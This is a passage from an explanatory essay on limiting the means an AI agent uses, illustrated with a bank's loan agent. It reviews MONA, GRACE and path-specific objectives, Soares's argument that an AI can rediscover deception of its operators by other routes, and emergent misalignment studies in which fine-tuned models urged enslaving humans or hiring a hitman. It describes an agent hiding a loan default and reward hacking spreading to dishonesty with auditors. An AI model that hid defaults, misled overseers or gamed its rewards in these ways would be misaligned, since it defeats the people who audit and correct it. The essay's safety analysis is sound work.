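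The design resembles Raz's exclusionary reasons, since a forbidden kind of action drops out of the comparison however well it would score. For the loan agent, the moral module could permit "lend what the applicant can afford" and forbid "lend in order to change the record of another loan". But a €400 loan might fit either description, a problem Jahn and colleagues acknowledge. The same movement can be described as moving a finger, pulling a trigger or committing murder, and moral rules apply to the description. The guard would need evidence of why the agent chose the loan, as a court does when it looks for an improper purpose.

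A more ambitious idea is to limit how an AI forms plans, instead of limiting its goals. The AI might consider only short plans, use few abstract concepts, or consider only actions whose effects stay within a small area. For example, a programmer who doesn't understand how a chess program evaluates positions can still stop its search from ever considering a queen sacrifice. Supporters hope that all generally intelligent systems share a few basic parts, such as a model of the world and a way of planning, so that limits on those parts would work for any of them.

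Nobody yet knows which limits would be sufficient. The chess example is also unusually easy because the program has an explicit list of possible moves that a programmer can edit, whereas a language model has no such list of plans. Even in chess, a program with this limit would fail to win games that require a queen sacrifice.

### Which proposals limit means

Most of these proposals limit means, and few have been near a language model.

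| Proposal | What it limits | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Task-directed AI | Means, by limiting the scope of the goal | Conceptual proposal |
| Behaviorist genie | What the AI models, and so which considerations it can use | Conceptual proposal |
| Path-specific objectives | Means, by removing credit for one causal route | Small simulations |
| MONA | Means, by removing credit for later rewards | A grid and two-step tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash |
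| GRACE | Means, by permitting only some kinds of action | Proofs of concept, including one with a language model |
| Constraining minds | Means, by limiting which plans an AI can form | Conceptual proposal |

None of them keeps data away from the system, so a bank would have to combine them with a filter or a short form. MONA has the best evidence, but its tests with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, used tasks with only two steps. More capable agents, working for hundreds of steps, could find strategies that did not arise in these tests.

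### Other routes to a forbidden plan

Nate Soares argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* that training an AI not to have particular thoughts may fail because its general abilities can lead it to the same conclusion another way. Soares imagines an AI that designs a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, and whose developers have trained it against every hint of deception. People in a laboratory check its instructions before carrying out the experiments. Johnson and Anand summarize the story in a set of class slides, also titled *Deep Deceptiveness*. In their summary, the AI notices that the operators' reviews cause delays. Its training blocks the thought of cutting out the operators, but not the general thought of starting a new line of reasoning to deal with the delay.

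Each later step may be ordinary problem-solving, yet together the steps can produce a plan that misleads the operators. More fundamentally, Soares argues that deceiving the operators really would help the AI reach its goal. Its developers can punish the deceptive thoughts they recognize, but deception would still help, and a good problem-solver will tend to discover this.

A ban on refinancing a loan to hide a default would leave the loan agent other ways to hide it. The agent could extend the repayment period, waive an instalment or suggest that the borrower use a credit card. Each might be reasonable on its own but would also keep the default off the records.

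One reply is that training might teach an AI to value honesty for its own sake. The AI would then use its general abilities to uphold the rule, much as an honest accountant looks for loopholes to close them. Whether training can reliably do this is an open question, and a model that has learned only to avoid punishment may look the same for a long time.

Path-specific objectives and MONA are a better reply because they don't depend on recognizing bad thoughts. If the agent gets no credit for the first loan's record, it gains nothing by extending the repayment period to protect that record. This removes the incentive for every plan that works through the record, including plans nobody has thought of. But path-specific objectives cover only the routes that designers have identified, and MONA covers only rewards that arrive after the current step. The agent may also have picked up other goals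 earlier in its training. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

### Will limited systems lose to agents?

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agent AIs will outcompete the more limited tool AIs. A tool AI only classifies, predicts or advises, and a person approves and carries out every action. An agent AI acts by itself and can learn how to learn. Gwern expects agents to be more intelligent as well as faster and more profitable, because choosing what to do next is part of solving almost any problem. If so, a company that keeps its AI to a narrow role will fall behind one that doesn't.

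Events have largely supported the economic half of this argument. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that AI companies are deliberately building agents because users want them. Some critics reply that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from learning to predict large amounts of fixed data, which requires no agency. That may be true of how developers create a model, but a company can still turn it into an agent afterwards.

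Gwern's argument is weaker against limits on an agent than against keeping AI systems as tools. The MONA agent takes actions and learns from rewards, and GRACE can contain almost any agent. Both give up some performance, and that loss matters most where success is easy to measure and surprising strategies are welcome, as in Go. In lending, the law already forbids some profitable strategies. A bank that refuses to use health data loses little to its competitors if regulators hold them to the same rule. Without enforcement, Gwern's argument applies to banks as well.

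### Narrow training with broad effects

All these proposals assume that developers can give a system a narrow objective without changing the rest of its behaviour. Emergent misalignment is evidence against that assumption. It occurs when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated areas.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (gave the finished model extra training) on 6,000 coding tasks. Each answer contained a security flaw and did not mention it. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of ordinary questions unrelated to code, up from 0% before. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband.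 The newer GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to about 50% of the questions after the same training.

The control experiments matter for purpose limitation because the same answers had very different effects depending on their apparent purpose. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that models learn from the apparent intent behind the examples as well as from their content.

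Lending data can have a similar effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. Adjusting its internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate only to between 21% and 24%. Filtering the examples may not be enough either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated number sequences, and researchers removed any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

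Later work makes the effect look less mysterious. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. Fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. Rewriting the training examples in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers.

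Li and colleagues reported results from each model's best-performing layer, which makes the correlation look somewhat stronger, though many other layers gave similar results. They also used a language model to score harmfulness, and its scores agreed only moderately with human ones. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found broad but uneven misalignment that could be partly predicted from the original model's internal activity. They tried different training schedules, but none taught the model the narrow task equally well with clearly better behaviour elsewhere.

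Other methods have been more successful. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Soligo and colleagues tried to avoid the broad effect by adding a training penalty based on how far the model's outputs drift from the original ones. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* cites research in which broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure, and a little further training on good examples reduced it.

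A bank that fine-tunes its agent on sound loan decisions therefore faces less risk than the original result suggests. The risk is greater if the agent learns to cheat, because other researchers have found that training models to exploit flaws in their scoring can also cause emergent misalignment. An agent rewarded for hiding one default with a second loan might also become less honest in other tasks, such as answering auditors. The bank should test the agent on those tasks too, starting with the requests that most resemble its training data.
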